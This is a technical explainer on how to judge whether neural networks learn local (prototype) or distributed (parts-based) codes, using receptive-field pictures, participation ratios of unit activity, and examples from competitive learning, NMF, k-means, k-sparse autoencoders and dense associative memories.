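Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, wanted a biologically plausible rule that needs no labels and no error signals from later layers. In the fast version of their algorithm, the hidden units are ranked by how strongly each image drives them. The top unit moves towards the image, and a lower-ranked one, such as the runner-up, moves away from it. The rest stay as they are. The change in a unit's weight from pixel $i$ is

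$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, g\,(x_i - s\,w_i), \qquad s = \sum_j |w_j|^{p-2}\, w_j x_j$$

where $g$ is 1 for the winner, $-\delta$ for the lower-ranked unit and 0 for all others. The quantity $s$ is the unit's input, which determines its rank. Subtracting $s\,w_i$ keeps the weights from growing without limit, and they settle where $\sum_i |w_i|^p = 1$. For MNIST, Krotov and Hopfield used $p=4$ and $\delta=0.4$. With $p=4$, a weight that is twice as large counts eight times as much in the ranking.

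The changes cancel on average when each weight is proportional to the average of $g\,x_i$. If a unit wins a share $P_{\text{win}}$ of the images and moves away from a share $P_{\text{away}}$, this gives

$$w_i \propto P_{\text{win}}\, m_i^{\text{win}} - \delta\, P_{\text{away}}\, m_i^{\text{away}}$$

where $m^{\text{win}}$ and $m^{\text{away}}$ are the mean images of the two groups. The first term is the prototype of ordinary competitive learning. The second subtracts a fainter prototype of the images that the unit nearly won. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and a pixel is on in 20% of the images the unit wins and in 90% of its near misses. Its weight is then proportional to $0.2 - 0.4\times0.9 = -0.16$. The negative areas therefore show where similar images have ink and the unit's own images mostly don't.

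In a layer with one unit for each of the four-pixel images, if ties break at random, the unit for 1010 is the runner-up about half the time for 1001 and about half the time for 0110. Its weights become proportional to (0.8, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2), compared with (1, 0, 1, 0) under ordinary competitive learning. A picture of these weights still shows a whole image.

Among the 20 random MNIST units that Krotov and Hopfield drew, the weights ranged from −0.48 to 0.585, although no pixel is ever negative. The learning rule explains the negative areas, so they need not be a sign of cancellation between many units, as in PCA.

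### The same pictures, read differently

Krotov and Hopfield concluded that their network used a code distributed over multiple units, not a set of templates. Two of the 20 fields looked to them like a slanted line and a corner, and another unit responded to both fours and fives. They drew the same conclusion from the activity patterns.

Their reading is compatible with whole-digit pictures because the units compete only during learning. When the network classifies an image, every unit with a positive weighted sum is active. The whole-image units in the four-pixel example behaved similarly when we lowered their thresholds. Krotov and Hopfield also raised each sum to a power, and classification worked best with a power of about 4.5. A unit with half the input of the strongest unit then has only about 4% of its activity, which makes the code closer to local but not fully local. A prototype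 is therefore better evidence that units competed during learning than that only one unit is active afterwards.

A network of the same size, trained on labels by backpropagation (the standard method of passing errors back through the layers), had about the same test error as the competing units, 1.5%. But its fields looked speckled and resembled neither digits nor strokes. They also had large weights near the edges of the image, where there is hardly ever ink.

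An architecture's name doesn't reliably show whether a network learned through competition either. *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025), for example, adds the same competitive rule to RBM training.

### Changing only the number of active units

A cleaner experiment keeps the architecture fixed as well as the data. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST. For each image, the network kept the $k$ largest activities, set the others to zero and reconstructed the image from what remained.

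With $k$ at around 100, the units learned small, local features. At 40, they learned longer strokes. At 10, their fields covered so much of a digit that, in Makhzani and Frey's view, they no longer divided the input into parts. When fewer units may be active, each has to account for more of the image. This matches what Tubiana and Monasson found in RBMs, where more units are strongly active as the weights become sparser.

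The visual rule is therefore a matter of degree. It also tends to make codes look more local than they are, since the fields already looked like wholes when ten units were active for each image, ten times as many as in a local code.

The intermediate code was the most useful for classification. A classifier trained on the hidden activities made 1.54% errors with $k=40$, 1.35% with $k=25$ and 2.10% with $k=10$. (Makhzani and Frey let more than $k$ units be active at this stage, 75 instead of 25 in the best case, because it worked slightly better. The number of active units in training and in use can differ here too.)

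### Wholes and parts of faces

The best-known comparison of this kind uses photographs of faces. Lee and Seung published it in 1999, and Hoyer later reproduced its central result on the same images. The data were 2,429 faces of 19 by 19 pixels, and each method had 49 units. All the methods approximate an image $x$ as a weighted sum of the units' images $w_k$:

$$x \approx \sum_k h_k w_k$$

The three methods differ in what values they allow the activities $h_k$ and the weights to take. Vector quantisation, which here means k-means, sets one activity to 1 and the rest to 0. PCA allows activities and weights to be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both to be zero or positive.

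Vector quantisation produced whole faces, as expected from a local code. NMF produced several versions of mouths, noses, eyes and other parts. Some PCA units looked like distorted faces, and many had no obvious meaning. PCA and NMF both give distributed codes, so the absence of competition between units wasn't enough to produce parts.

NMF tends to learn parts because its units can't cancel each other. Suppose a unit's image is a whole face with bright, bared teeth. In PCA, that unit can help represent a face with a closed mouth, because another unit can subtract the teeth. NMF can't subtract them, so the unit is of little use for closed mouths. A unit that contains only a nose is useful for any face with a similar nose, whatever the mouth looks like.

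NMF can still learn whole images under this constraint if it has enough units. Apart from rescaling, four units can rebuild the four-pixel images exactly in two ways. The units can be whole images, or they can be half-images in which the off pixel has a weight of zero, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for the left-hand 10. Three pairs of pixels give eight possible images, which take eight whole-image units to rebuild but only six half-image units. The advantage of parts therefore depends on having far fewer units than kinds of input, as with 49 units for 2,429 faces.

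### Why non-negative weights don't guarantee parts

*Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2001) applied NMF to another collection of faces, the ORL database, and got fields that covered the whole face. Hoyer reran the experiment and confirmed this. Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to alignment. People had lined up the faces in the first collection by hand, so a nose nearly always fell on the same pixels. If the nose's position varies between photographs, no fixed group of pixels corresponds to it.

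Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, worked out conditions under which NMF must find the true parts:

- Every image is a sum of parts, each of which appears in one of several positions.
- Each part in each position lights at least one pixel that no other part or position lights.
- The dataset contains every combination of positions.

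They prove that the solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the units. (The proof concerns linearly independent units, which excludes the whole-image solution for the four-pixel data, since 1010 and 0101 add up to the same image as 1001 and 0110.) Real photographs are unlikely to meet these conditions, because no collection of faces contains every pair of eyes with every mouth.

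The images must also contain dark pixels to determine a single set of units. If every pixel in every image is brighter than some positive amount, we can mix a little uniform grey into every unit's image and adjust the activities to compensate. The reconstruction stays perfect, so many different sets of units fit the data equally well.

To test the theory, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's published algorithm recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the units' fields. The torso is in every image, so the data don't determine which limb's unit should include it. A reader who saw only those fields might think a limb and the torso formed one part.

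Hoyer's method lets the researcher choose the sparseness of the weights or the activities. On the ORL faces, raising the sparseness of the weights to between 0.5 and 0.75 changed the learned features from whole faces to parts of faces. On the well-aligned faces, he got whole faces both when he lowered the sparseness of the weights to 0.2 and when he raised that of the activities to 0.8 without constraining the sparseness of the weights. The second result resembled vector quantisation, because each unit had to represent more of the image.

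RBMs behave similarly. In *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary RBM on the ORL faces, and its fields generally covered the whole face. When they added a penalty on the square of every negative weight, the fields became recognisable parts of faces. The ordinary RBM is a direct exception to the visual rule, because its code is distributed even though its fields cover the whole face. Not all ordinary RBMs learn such fields, since the one in the four-network comparison learned confined strokes.

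### Scoring parts against a known answer

Faces have no agreed list of correct parts. In *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, Spratling (2006) objected that researchers had assessed NMF's parts only subjectively, and tested NMF on images with known parts. Each image is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels that can contain any of eight horizontal and eight vertical bars, each with a probability of one in eight.

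Spratling counted a unit as representing a bar if the weights on that bar added up to twice the total for any other row or column, and if each of those weights exceeded the unit's mean positive weight. The second requirement matters because many versions of NMF learned bars with missing pixels, which were random fragments of parts. A reader looking at a figure could easily mistake such a fragment for a part, because it is also localized.

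With 32 units and 100 training images, most versions of NMF did poorly, but Hoyer's version with sparse weights found 15.7 of the 16 bars on average. A competitive network found 15.9. Competition produces prototypes only if the winner takes the whole input, and this network learned bars because its units compete for individual pixels. An active unit blocks the pixels it has strong weights for from reaching the other units, which can still respond to the rest of the image. Several units can therefore be active together, each accounting for its own bar.

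### Edges from clustering

The most serious counterexample to the visual rule comes from small patches of photographs. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, cut random 8-by-8-pixel patches from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. They adjusted each patch to the same average brightness and contrast, and in some experiments also whitened the patches. They then trained sparse autoencoders, sparse RBMs, k-means and Gaussian mixtures on the patches.

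On whitened patches, all these methods learned similar fields, mostly edges confined to a small area. An edge looks like a typical part, and this was expected for autoencoders and RBMs. But k-means is a form of competitive learning that assigns each patch to exactly one unit, so its code is local. *Learning Feature Representations with K-Means* (Coates and Ng, 2012) is a later book chapter on the method.

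The edges that k-means finds are prototypes. An 8-by-8 patch covers a sixteenth of the photograph, which is too small an area to contain most objects. If the patch isn't nearly uniform, it often contains a single boundary between a lighter and a darker surface. Once such patches have been adjusted to have the same overall brightness and contrast, they differ mainly in the position and direction of the boundary. K-means groups patches in which these are similar, and the average of each group is an edge.

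The argument depends on how many parts an input usually contains. Suppose each of ten possible edges appears independently in 2% of patches. Then 91% of the patches with any edge have exactly one, so the whole patch is nearly always a single part. In Spratling's images, only 31% of the images with any bar have exactly one, so averaging similar images would tend to give combinations of bars.

Whitening matters because neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar brightness. In the two-pixel example from the preprocessing discussion, the variance is 4 along the direction in which both pixels brighten together and 1 along the direction in which they differ. If the values follow a normal distribution, splitting the data into two clusters by shared brightness reduces the mean squared error by 2.55, while splitting by the difference reduces it by only 0.64. K-means on the original pixels therefore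 sorts mainly by broad patches of light and dark. After whitening, both directions have a variance of 1, and finer structure can determine the clusters. *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* gives a theoretical account of this, relating k-means units to ICA units.

Whitening also changes what a typical input looks like. The matrix in the two-pixel example turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5) but leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so it weakens uniform areas relative to boundaries. A whitened patch is therefore strongest near the boundary it contains and faint elsewhere, and so is the mean of several such patches. To decide whether a field is a prototype, one has to compare it with typical inputs as the network receives them, rather than with whole photographs or an idea of what a part should look like.

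Hoyer's experiments fit this explanation. Making the activities sparse produced whole faces from face images and oriented edges from filtered patches of natural images. Plain NMF produced round blobs from the same patches. Makhzani and Frey also got edges from CIFAR-10 patches, with 50 of 1,000 units active. At a much larger scale, Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used k-means and a second clustering method to learn 150,000 features from tens of millions of images. Some of the features responded to human faces.

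The k-means units of Coates and colleagues also show that the same picture can go with two different codes. After training, they computed the units' activities in two ways. The first gives the nearest unit an activity of 1 and all others 0. The second measures the distance $z_k$ from the patch to each unit's weights, takes the average distance $\bar z$, and sets

$$y_k = \max(0,\ \bar z - z_k)$$

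Roughly half the units, those that are closer than average, are then active. The first code is local and the second is distributed, although both have the same weights and therefore the same receptive fields. K-means gave the best results in the study, with 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest published figure at the time.

### From picture to likely code

The third column of this table gives the main alternative to rule out before accepting the likely code in the second.

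| Picture | Likely code | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole typical inputs | Local | Several units are active at once, as in the $k$-sparse autoencoder with $k=10$, or the units compete only during training. |
| Whole inputs with negative areas | Local, with units that also learn from near misses | The units cancel each other, as in PCA, or belong to an RBM with whole-face fields. |
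| Confined pieces that together cover the input | Sparse distributed | Each unit receives only a small patch, or a penalty forced the weights to be sparse. |
| A sharp piece on a grey or blank background | Distributed | Too few competing units have averaged away the rest of the input. Retrain with more units. |
| Edges that look like typical patches | Undecided | Both codes produce these. Find out how many units are active for each patch. |
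| Pieces with gaps or faint extra shapes | Distributed, with imperfect parts | The pieces are arbitrary fragments, or several units share something that is present in every input. |
| Speckle with no clear shape | Intricate distributed | The units are dead, or the figure shows the inputs in the wrong order. |
| Some wholes and some pieces | Mixed | The pieces come from competing units that each cover several kinds of input. |

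## How to check the pictures against unit activity

A receptive field shows one unit's weights, whereas "local" and "distributed" describe how activity spreads over a whole layer. Checking what the pictures suggest therefore requires running inputs through the trained network and recording every unit's activity in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Counting the active units in a row shows how many represent that input, and reading down a column shows which inputs activate that unit.

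### Active units per input

The simplest way to count active units is to use a cut-off. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), for example, treats a hidden unit as active if the size of its activity exceeds a small number $\varepsilon$. This works well for on/off units, but when activity is graded, the count depends on the cut-off. In the MNIST-trained RBM of Tubiana and Monasson, about 160 units were active, but only about 20 of them were strongly active.

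Their participation ratio avoids a cut-off. For activities $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and an exponent $a$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}_a = \frac{\left(\sum_j |h_j|^a\right)^2}{\sum_j |h_j|^{2a}}$$

If $K$ units are equally active and the rest are silent, the ratio is $K$ for any $a$. Doubling all the activities doesn't change the ratio, so one can compare networks whose activities differ in overall size. The exponent $a$ controls how much weakly active units count.

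For six units with activities (4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is $12^2/36 = 4$ when $a=1$. It is $36^2/516$, or about 2.5, when $a=2$, and $132^2/8196$, or about 2.1, when $a=3$. Of these exponents, only $a=3$ gives a ratio close to 2, the number of strongly active units.

The error at low exponents grows with the size of the layer, because weakly active units usually outnumber strongly active ones. If 20 units have an activity of 10 and 380 have an activity of 1, the ratio is 141 for $a=1$, 28 for $a=2$ and 21 for $a=3$. Tubiana and Monasson used $a=3$ because, in their theory of large networks with random weights, the bias disappears at $a=3$ but remains at $a=2$ however large the network is.

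Neuroscientists mostly use $a=1$, in the form of a sparseness score. For $N$ units, the score is

$$s = \frac{1-\mathrm{PR}_1/N}{1-1/N}$$

*Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* describes a score of 0 as a dense code in which every unit is always active, and a score of 1 as a local code. The six units above score 0.4, as they would if four were equally active and two were silent. Hoyer's sparseness score also depends only on $\mathrm{PR}_1$ and the number of units, so it has the same bias when applied to activities.

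A high exponent ignores weak activity, even if that activity carries information. One can test whether it does by setting the weakly active units to zero and measuring how much worse the network reconstructs or classifies its inputs.

The activities to count are those that the next layer receives, which depend on the units' output function as well as their weights and thresholds. When we lowered the thresholds of the four-pixel whole-image units from 1 to −1, the image 1010 gave them inputs of 3, 1, 1 and −1 relative to threshold. Three of these units are equally active if they are on/off. Rectified linear units pass on 3, 1, 1 and 0, for which the participation ratio is 2.3 with $a=1$ and 1.15 with $a=3$. With the same weights and thresholds, the on/off layer therefore has a distributed code and the rectified layer has a nearly local one.

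### Inputs and classes per unit

The same formulas also apply to a column of the table, with inputs in place of units. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* uses the fraction of stimuli to which a cell responds. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* instead computes $\mathrm{PR}_1$ for each hidden unit of a trained network and divides it by the number of inputs.

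Weak activity can distort this figure badly. Suppose a unit has an activity of 10 for one input in a hundred and 1 for the rest. Then $\mathrm{PR}_1/100$ is 0.60, which suggests that the unit responds to most inputs. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) warns that the measure can be very misleading about a neural code. It cites an average of 0.34 for cells in the macaque hippocampus, which is very different from its own results for the share of stimuli that activate a cell.

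Counting along the rows doesn't replace counting down the columns. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two kinds of sparseness are surprisingly poorly correlated for some codes. For an extreme example, suppose four units have activities of (10, 1, 1, 1) for every input. With $a=3$, the participation ratio of each row is almost exactly 1, as in a local code. But every column is flat, so the layer can't distinguish between inputs.

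In that example, one unit has a larger scale than the others. The scale of rectified units can be arbitrary, so, as with weight images, one should multiply each activity by the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector before counting.

The code depends on how many kinds of input activate a unit, so it also helps to count classes. If the data have labels, one can average a unit's activity over each class and compute the participation ratio of those averages. For handwritten digits, a unit that responds only to sevens scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to fours and nines scores 2. The measure does not separate kinds of input that share a label, so a unit for one style of seven gets the same score as a unit for all sevens.

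Duplicate units inflate the count per input. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* also measures the average absolute correlation between hidden units to detect them. Before counting, one can merge units whose activities are almost perfectly correlated.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) uses "participation ratio" for a different quantity, a soft count of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which measures how many dimensions the activity of the whole layer occupies. Either quantity can be high while the other is low. A local code with ten units for ten equally common inputs has only one active unit per input, but its activity occupies nine dimensions. If the ten units are instead identical copies of one unit, they can all be active at once, but their activity occupies only one dimension.

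### Units that contribute nearly as much as the largest

An active unit may have little effect on the output, so one can also measure how much each unit contributes. A unit's contribution to an output is its activity times its weight to that output. For each input, one counts how many other units contribute more than, say, 90% as much as the largest contributor. In a local code, this count should be zero.

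This count can miss units that matter only as a group. If one unit contributes 1 and 20 others contribute 0.5 each, none of the 20 reaches the 90% cut-off, but together they contribute 10/11 of the total. The participation ratio of these contributions, with $a=3$, is about 9. It therefore helps to report both the count and the participation ratio, or to try several cut-offs.

None of these measures has a natural value at which a code stops being local, so they work best for comparing networks, or versions of one network that differ in a single setting. Comparing a network at different points in training needs more care. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that measured sparseness can fall while a model learns a sparse code.

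### Dense associative memory

A network with adjustable competition makes it possible to see whether pictures and counts change together. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, built one by generalising the Hopfield network. A Hopfield network stores patterns, called memories, and completes a damaged pattern by changing one unit at a time until it reaches a state of low energy. The general form of the energy is

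$$E(x) = -\sum_k F\left(\sum_i w_{ki}\,x_i\right)$$

where $x$ is the current state, $w_k$ is memory $k$, and the sum in brackets measures how well the two match. The classical network uses $F(z)=z^2$. Krotov and Hopfield used $z^n$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ as large as 30.

To classify digits, they gave each memory 784 pixel weights and ten label weights, one for each digit. The network receives the pixels and fills in the label in one step. Krotov and Hopfield show that this amounts to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, in which each memory is a hidden unit with activity

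$$y_k = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_{ki}\,x_i\right)^{n-1}$$

With $n=2$, these are rectified linear units. Higher powers exaggerate the differences between units. Suppose one memory matches the image best and 100 others match it 70% as well. The combined activity of the others is 70 times that of the best one with $n=2$, but only 0.3% of it with $n=30$.

The power also affects what the memories learn. If one memory determines the answer almost alone, its weights must contain all the information the network needs about that image, whereas many contributing memories can share that information. Competitive learning produces prototypes for a similar reason, although this network learns from labels by backpropagation and has no rule that selects a single winner.

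Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories on MNIST and drew 25 random memories from each of four networks, with $n$ = 2, 3, 20 and 30. Near the end of training, most label weights are close to +1 or −1, so they could also count the digit classes for which a memory has a positive label weight, which they call the classes it votes for. For each test image, they counted how many memories contributed more than 90% as much as the largest contributor.

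| | Small $n$ | $n=30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | With $n$ = 2 or 3, no memory looks like a digit | Most memories look like whole digits or large portions of them |
| Classes per memory | Three to five for most memories | One for more than 40% of memories |
| Memories contributing over 90% of the largest contribution | Often many | Only the largest itself for more than 8,000 of 10,000 test images |

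The pictures and counts change together gradually as the power $n$ increases. Krotov and Hopfield report that the result for contributions isn't sensitive to the 90% cut-off. With $n=20$, many memories look like digits, surrounded by margins of near-zero weights where stroke thickness varies. At intermediate powers, some memories behave like shared features and others like prototypes. Even with $n=30$, a few memories don't resemble any digit.

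At low powers, however, the memories spread over the image rather than resembling pen strokes, and look like patterns that could help to recognise several digits. The code is distributed, but its pictures are closer to those of an intricate RBM than a compositional one. Someone who expected every distributed code to show neat parts would not recognise this one from the pictures, though it is clear from the counts. Krotov and Hopfield proposed counting classes partly because it also works for data such as genomes, where the weights have no natural layout that would make them readable.

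### How many training images make up a memory

Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, measured the same transition from the weights. They trained networks with 100 memories on only 200 images of digits and wrote each memory as a weighted sum of those images. Because there were fewer images than pixels, there was normally only one way to do this.

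At low $n$, each memory was a mixture of many digits, with small positive and negative weights. Above a certain $n$, the largest weight in the mixture began to rise, and at high $n$ a few images of the same digit were enough to rebuild a memory. The transition also depended on the temperature, the number by which the network divides each match before raising it to the power $n$. At high temperatures and intermediate $n$, rebuilding a typical memory took about 50 to 100 images.

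This measure describes what a unit's weights consist of, not how many units represent an input. A prototype that averages 80 sevens and a copy of a single seven score very differently, but both can belong to a local code.

Boukacem and colleagues also found that pictures drawn too early in training can be misleading. With $n=30$, all the memories started out almost identical and soon looked like a 1. They then split into groups, some of which resembled mixtures of 4, 7 and 9 before splitting again into separate digits. While the memories are identical, they all respond equally to any given image, so a count taken then would make the code look distributed. Both the pictures and the counts should therefore come from the finished network.

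The name "dense associative memory" doesn't settle the matter either, because later versions differ in how many hidden units can be active:

- Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, allow at most one active hidden unit, which makes their network a mixture model. When they trained it on MNIST with 25 hidden units, it learned prototypes, as one would expect.
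- *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) uses hidden units with a threshold. Several can be active for one memory, and each can take part in several memories, so the code is distributed.

### Prototypes without prototype units

Krotov and Hopfield found prototypes at high powers, but McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, found them in the classical Hopfield network, where $n=2$. The findings differ because McAlister et al. use "prototype" to mean a state that the network settles into, rather than the weights of one unit.

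Their network has a weight between every two units, and storing a pattern adds the product of the two units' values (+1 or −1) to that weight. Suppose it stores $\eta$ noisy examples of a pattern $\psi$, each with a fraction $p$ of its values flipped. Each value agrees with $\psi$ on average to the extent $1-2p$, so the examples together add about

$$\eta\,(1-2p)^2\,\psi_i\psi_j$$

to the weight between units $i$ and $j$. With 100 examples and $p=0.2$, this is the same as storing $\psi$ itself 36 times, although the network has never received $\psi$.

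The standard test in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025) used 256 units and 100 noisy examples of each of 20 prototypes. A network of this size can normally store about 35 random patterns. None of the 2,000 examples was stable, but the network settled into prototypes. McAlister and colleagues stress that the mechanism is very different from the one in dense associative memories.

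One can rewrite this network with one hidden unit for each stored example. When the network is in a prototype state, all 100 examples of that prototype match it about equally well, so about 100 hidden units are active to a similar degree. The state's representation in the hidden layer is therefore distributed, even though the state looks like a whole typical input.

Cowsik and Sriram (2026), in *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, show how this can make the effect of $n$ seem reversed. They stored black-and-white versions of Fashion-MNIST images as fixed memories, started the network at a picture of an ankle boot and let it settle. At high $n$, it stayed at that exact picture. As they lowered $n$, it settled into a typical boot, then a typical shoe, and finally a nearly blank image.

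In both experiments, a higher power means that fewer memories determine the result. Krotov and Hopfield trained the memories, so a memory that had to determine the result by itself became a prototype. Cowsik and Sriram kept the memories fixed, so a single memory could only reproduce the image it stored, and producing a prototype required combining many memories.

The number of examples also affects which patterns are stable. Cowsik and Sriram analysed artificial patterns arranged in a tree, where each pattern is a noisy copy of the one above it. The network stores only the bottom level. With $n=3$ and a quarter of the values flipped at each step, only the stored examples were stable when each pattern had about six neighbours in the tree. With 15 neighbours, patterns at every level were stable, and with 60, only the top pattern was. A figure of prototypes should therefore make clear whether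 it shows weights or states the network settles into, because only prototypes in the weights suggest a local code.

### The k-sparse autoencoder

In Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder, the researcher sets the number $k$ of active units directly. The network computes the activities $z = W^{\top}x+b$ for an image $x$, then reconstructs the image from the $k$ largest, using the same weights $W$. Each unit therefore has a single weight image, and training on an image changes the weights of only the $k$ selected units. Choosing the $k$ largest activities is the only nonlinear step, so differences between the pictures can't come from different activation functions.

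In the 1,000-unit MNIST network, the receptive fields grew from short strokes to nearly whole digits as $k$ fell from 100 to 10. Makhzani and Frey saw the same trend with 4,000 hidden units on NORB, a dataset of photographs of toys.

Fixing the number of active units per input also fixes the average share of images for which a unit is active. With 1,000 units, that average is 1% at $k=10$ and 10% at $k=100$. Individual units can differ widely from the average. If 700 of the units were dead, the remaining 300 would be active for an average of 3.3% of the images at $k=10$.

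Dead units are a risk when $k$ is small. Makhzani and Frey noticed that in the first few passes through the data, the network assigned units to groups of images much as k-means does, and the remaining units received no training. To prevent this, they started at $k=100$ and lowered it gradually over the first half of training. Two networks with the same final $k$ can therefore have different numbers of working units, depending on how $k$ changed during training.

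At most $k$ units matter for an image, and even a unit with one of the $k$ largest activities may not be needed to reconstruct it. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, the biases are zero, and an image equals the weights of unit 1. If the weights of unit 2 have a dot product of 0.5 with those of unit 1, unit 2 has an activity of 0.5, although unit 1 alone could reconstruct the image.

Makhzani and Frey prove a condition under which this kind of overlap does no harm. Suppose an image is a sum of $k$ weight vectors of length 1, with positive activities between $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$, and let $\mu$ be the largest dot product, in absolute value, between the weights of any two units. The $k$ largest activities then belong to the right units if

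$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2\,z_{\max}}$$

For ten equally active units, $\mu$ can be at most 0.05. Strokes in different places can meet this condition, but whole digits overlap far too much. Units with whole-digit fields can activate each other merely because their fields look alike, which makes a local code seem more distributed than it is. Applying the participation ratio to the $k$ activities would show how many are large.

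### What the two settings share

Raising $n$ and lowering $k$ both leave fewer units to account for each input during training. In both networks, each unit's weights then came to cover more of a typical input, and the counts and the pictures moved in the same direction. This supports the visual rule more strongly than a comparison of different architectures does, because most other things stayed the same. (Krotov and Hopfield did adjust some training settings for each $n$.)

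Distributed codes looked different across the experiments. With many active units, the k-sparse autoencoder learned strokes, while the dense associative memory learned mixtures of digits. The networks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One plausible reason is that the autoencoder has to reconstruct every pixel, whereas the dense associative memory, as a classifier, only has to separate the classes.

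### Why accuracy does not reveal the code

A classifier can separate digits by comparing them with whole templates or by combining evidence from many features. Both kinds of receptive field gave similar accuracy on MNIST, both in the comparison of four networks and within the dense associative memory. With $n=2$, the dense associative memory's memories look like mixtures of digits, and its error was about 1.6%. It did slightly better with $n=3$, and Krotov and Hopfield describe its performance as still competitive at about $n=20$, where many memories are prototypes.

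The error also doesn't always rise or fall steadily as the code becomes more local. On MNIST, the k-sparse autoencoder had a lower error with $k=25$ than with $k=40$ or $k=10$. On NORB, its error was 10.4% with $k=200$, 8.6% with $k=150$ and 9.5% with $k=75$. An error slightly above the minimum could therefore mean either too many active units or too few.

The ranking also depends on what comes after the hidden layer. Makhzani and Frey found the short strokes at $k=100$ too primitive for a linear classifier, but suggested that they could be a good starting point for training a deep network, whose later layers can combine them.

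Codes with similar accuracy can still behave differently on unusual inputs. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that dense associative memories resist adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause a wrong answer) significantly better with prototypes than with features. According to McAlister and colleagues, adversarial images made for one low-$n$ network sometimes fooled other low-$n$ networks but not high-$n$ ones. High-$n$ networks were still vulnerable to images made specifically for them. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, cautions against extending the result to other networks that use high powers, so robustness can't replace counting active units either.

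## How to find what a unit in a deep layer responds to

Counting active units works in any layer, but drawing receptive fields from weights works only in the first. A deeper unit's weights connect it to other units instead of pixels, so they don't form an image. Researchers have to experiment to find what activates the unit, using either real inputs or an artificial one built for the purpose.

Multiplying the weights of successive layers together doesn't help unless the units are linear. Suppose the first layer has rectified linear units for the four-pixel images 1010 and 0101, with weights of (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) and thresholds of 0. A second-layer unit adds up their activities, which gives

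$$y = |x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4|$$

This is 2 for 1010 and 0101, and 0 for 1001 and 0110. But the two sets of weights add up to (0, 0, 0, 0), so the combined picture is blank. The unit responds to two images that share no active pixels, which makes it a good test of the methods below.

### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activity and look at the top few, often nine. Many deep networks for images are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every position in the image, which creates many copies of each unit. Researchers usually treat these copies as one unit and use their average or peak activity. If each copy receives only a small window of the image, it makes sense to show just the window where the activity peaks.

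A unit that responds weakly to many things can look as if it represents only one when judged by its top inputs. Suppose a unit is tested on 50,000 photographs and has an activity of 10 for 20 pictures of lighthouses, 4 for 10,000 assorted pictures and 0 for the rest. Its top nine inputs are all lighthouses, yet the lighthouse pictures account for only 0.5% of its total activity. A layer of such units could have a distributed code even though each unit looks like a detector for one kind of object.

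Features that occur together cause a similar mistake. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear with dogs' faces. The top photographs for an eye unit and for a face unit could be the same, so someone looking at them could mistake the eye unit for a face unit.

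The choice of dataset matters as well. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that represents each sentence by the activities of 768 units. They took sentences from four collections and, for individual units in the last layer, looked at the ten from each collection that activated the unit most strongly. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the unit, but that meaning would have depended on which collection they used.

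Two annotators, who didn't know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets but in only 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection covers its own region and so has its own extremes. Random directions that combined many units gave patterns about as often as single units did. A shared theme among the top inputs is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for that theme. The apparent pattern also depends on which inputs the dataset contains. If a dataset lacked 0101, the four-pixel unit would seem to respond to 1010 alone.

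### Samples from the whole range of activity

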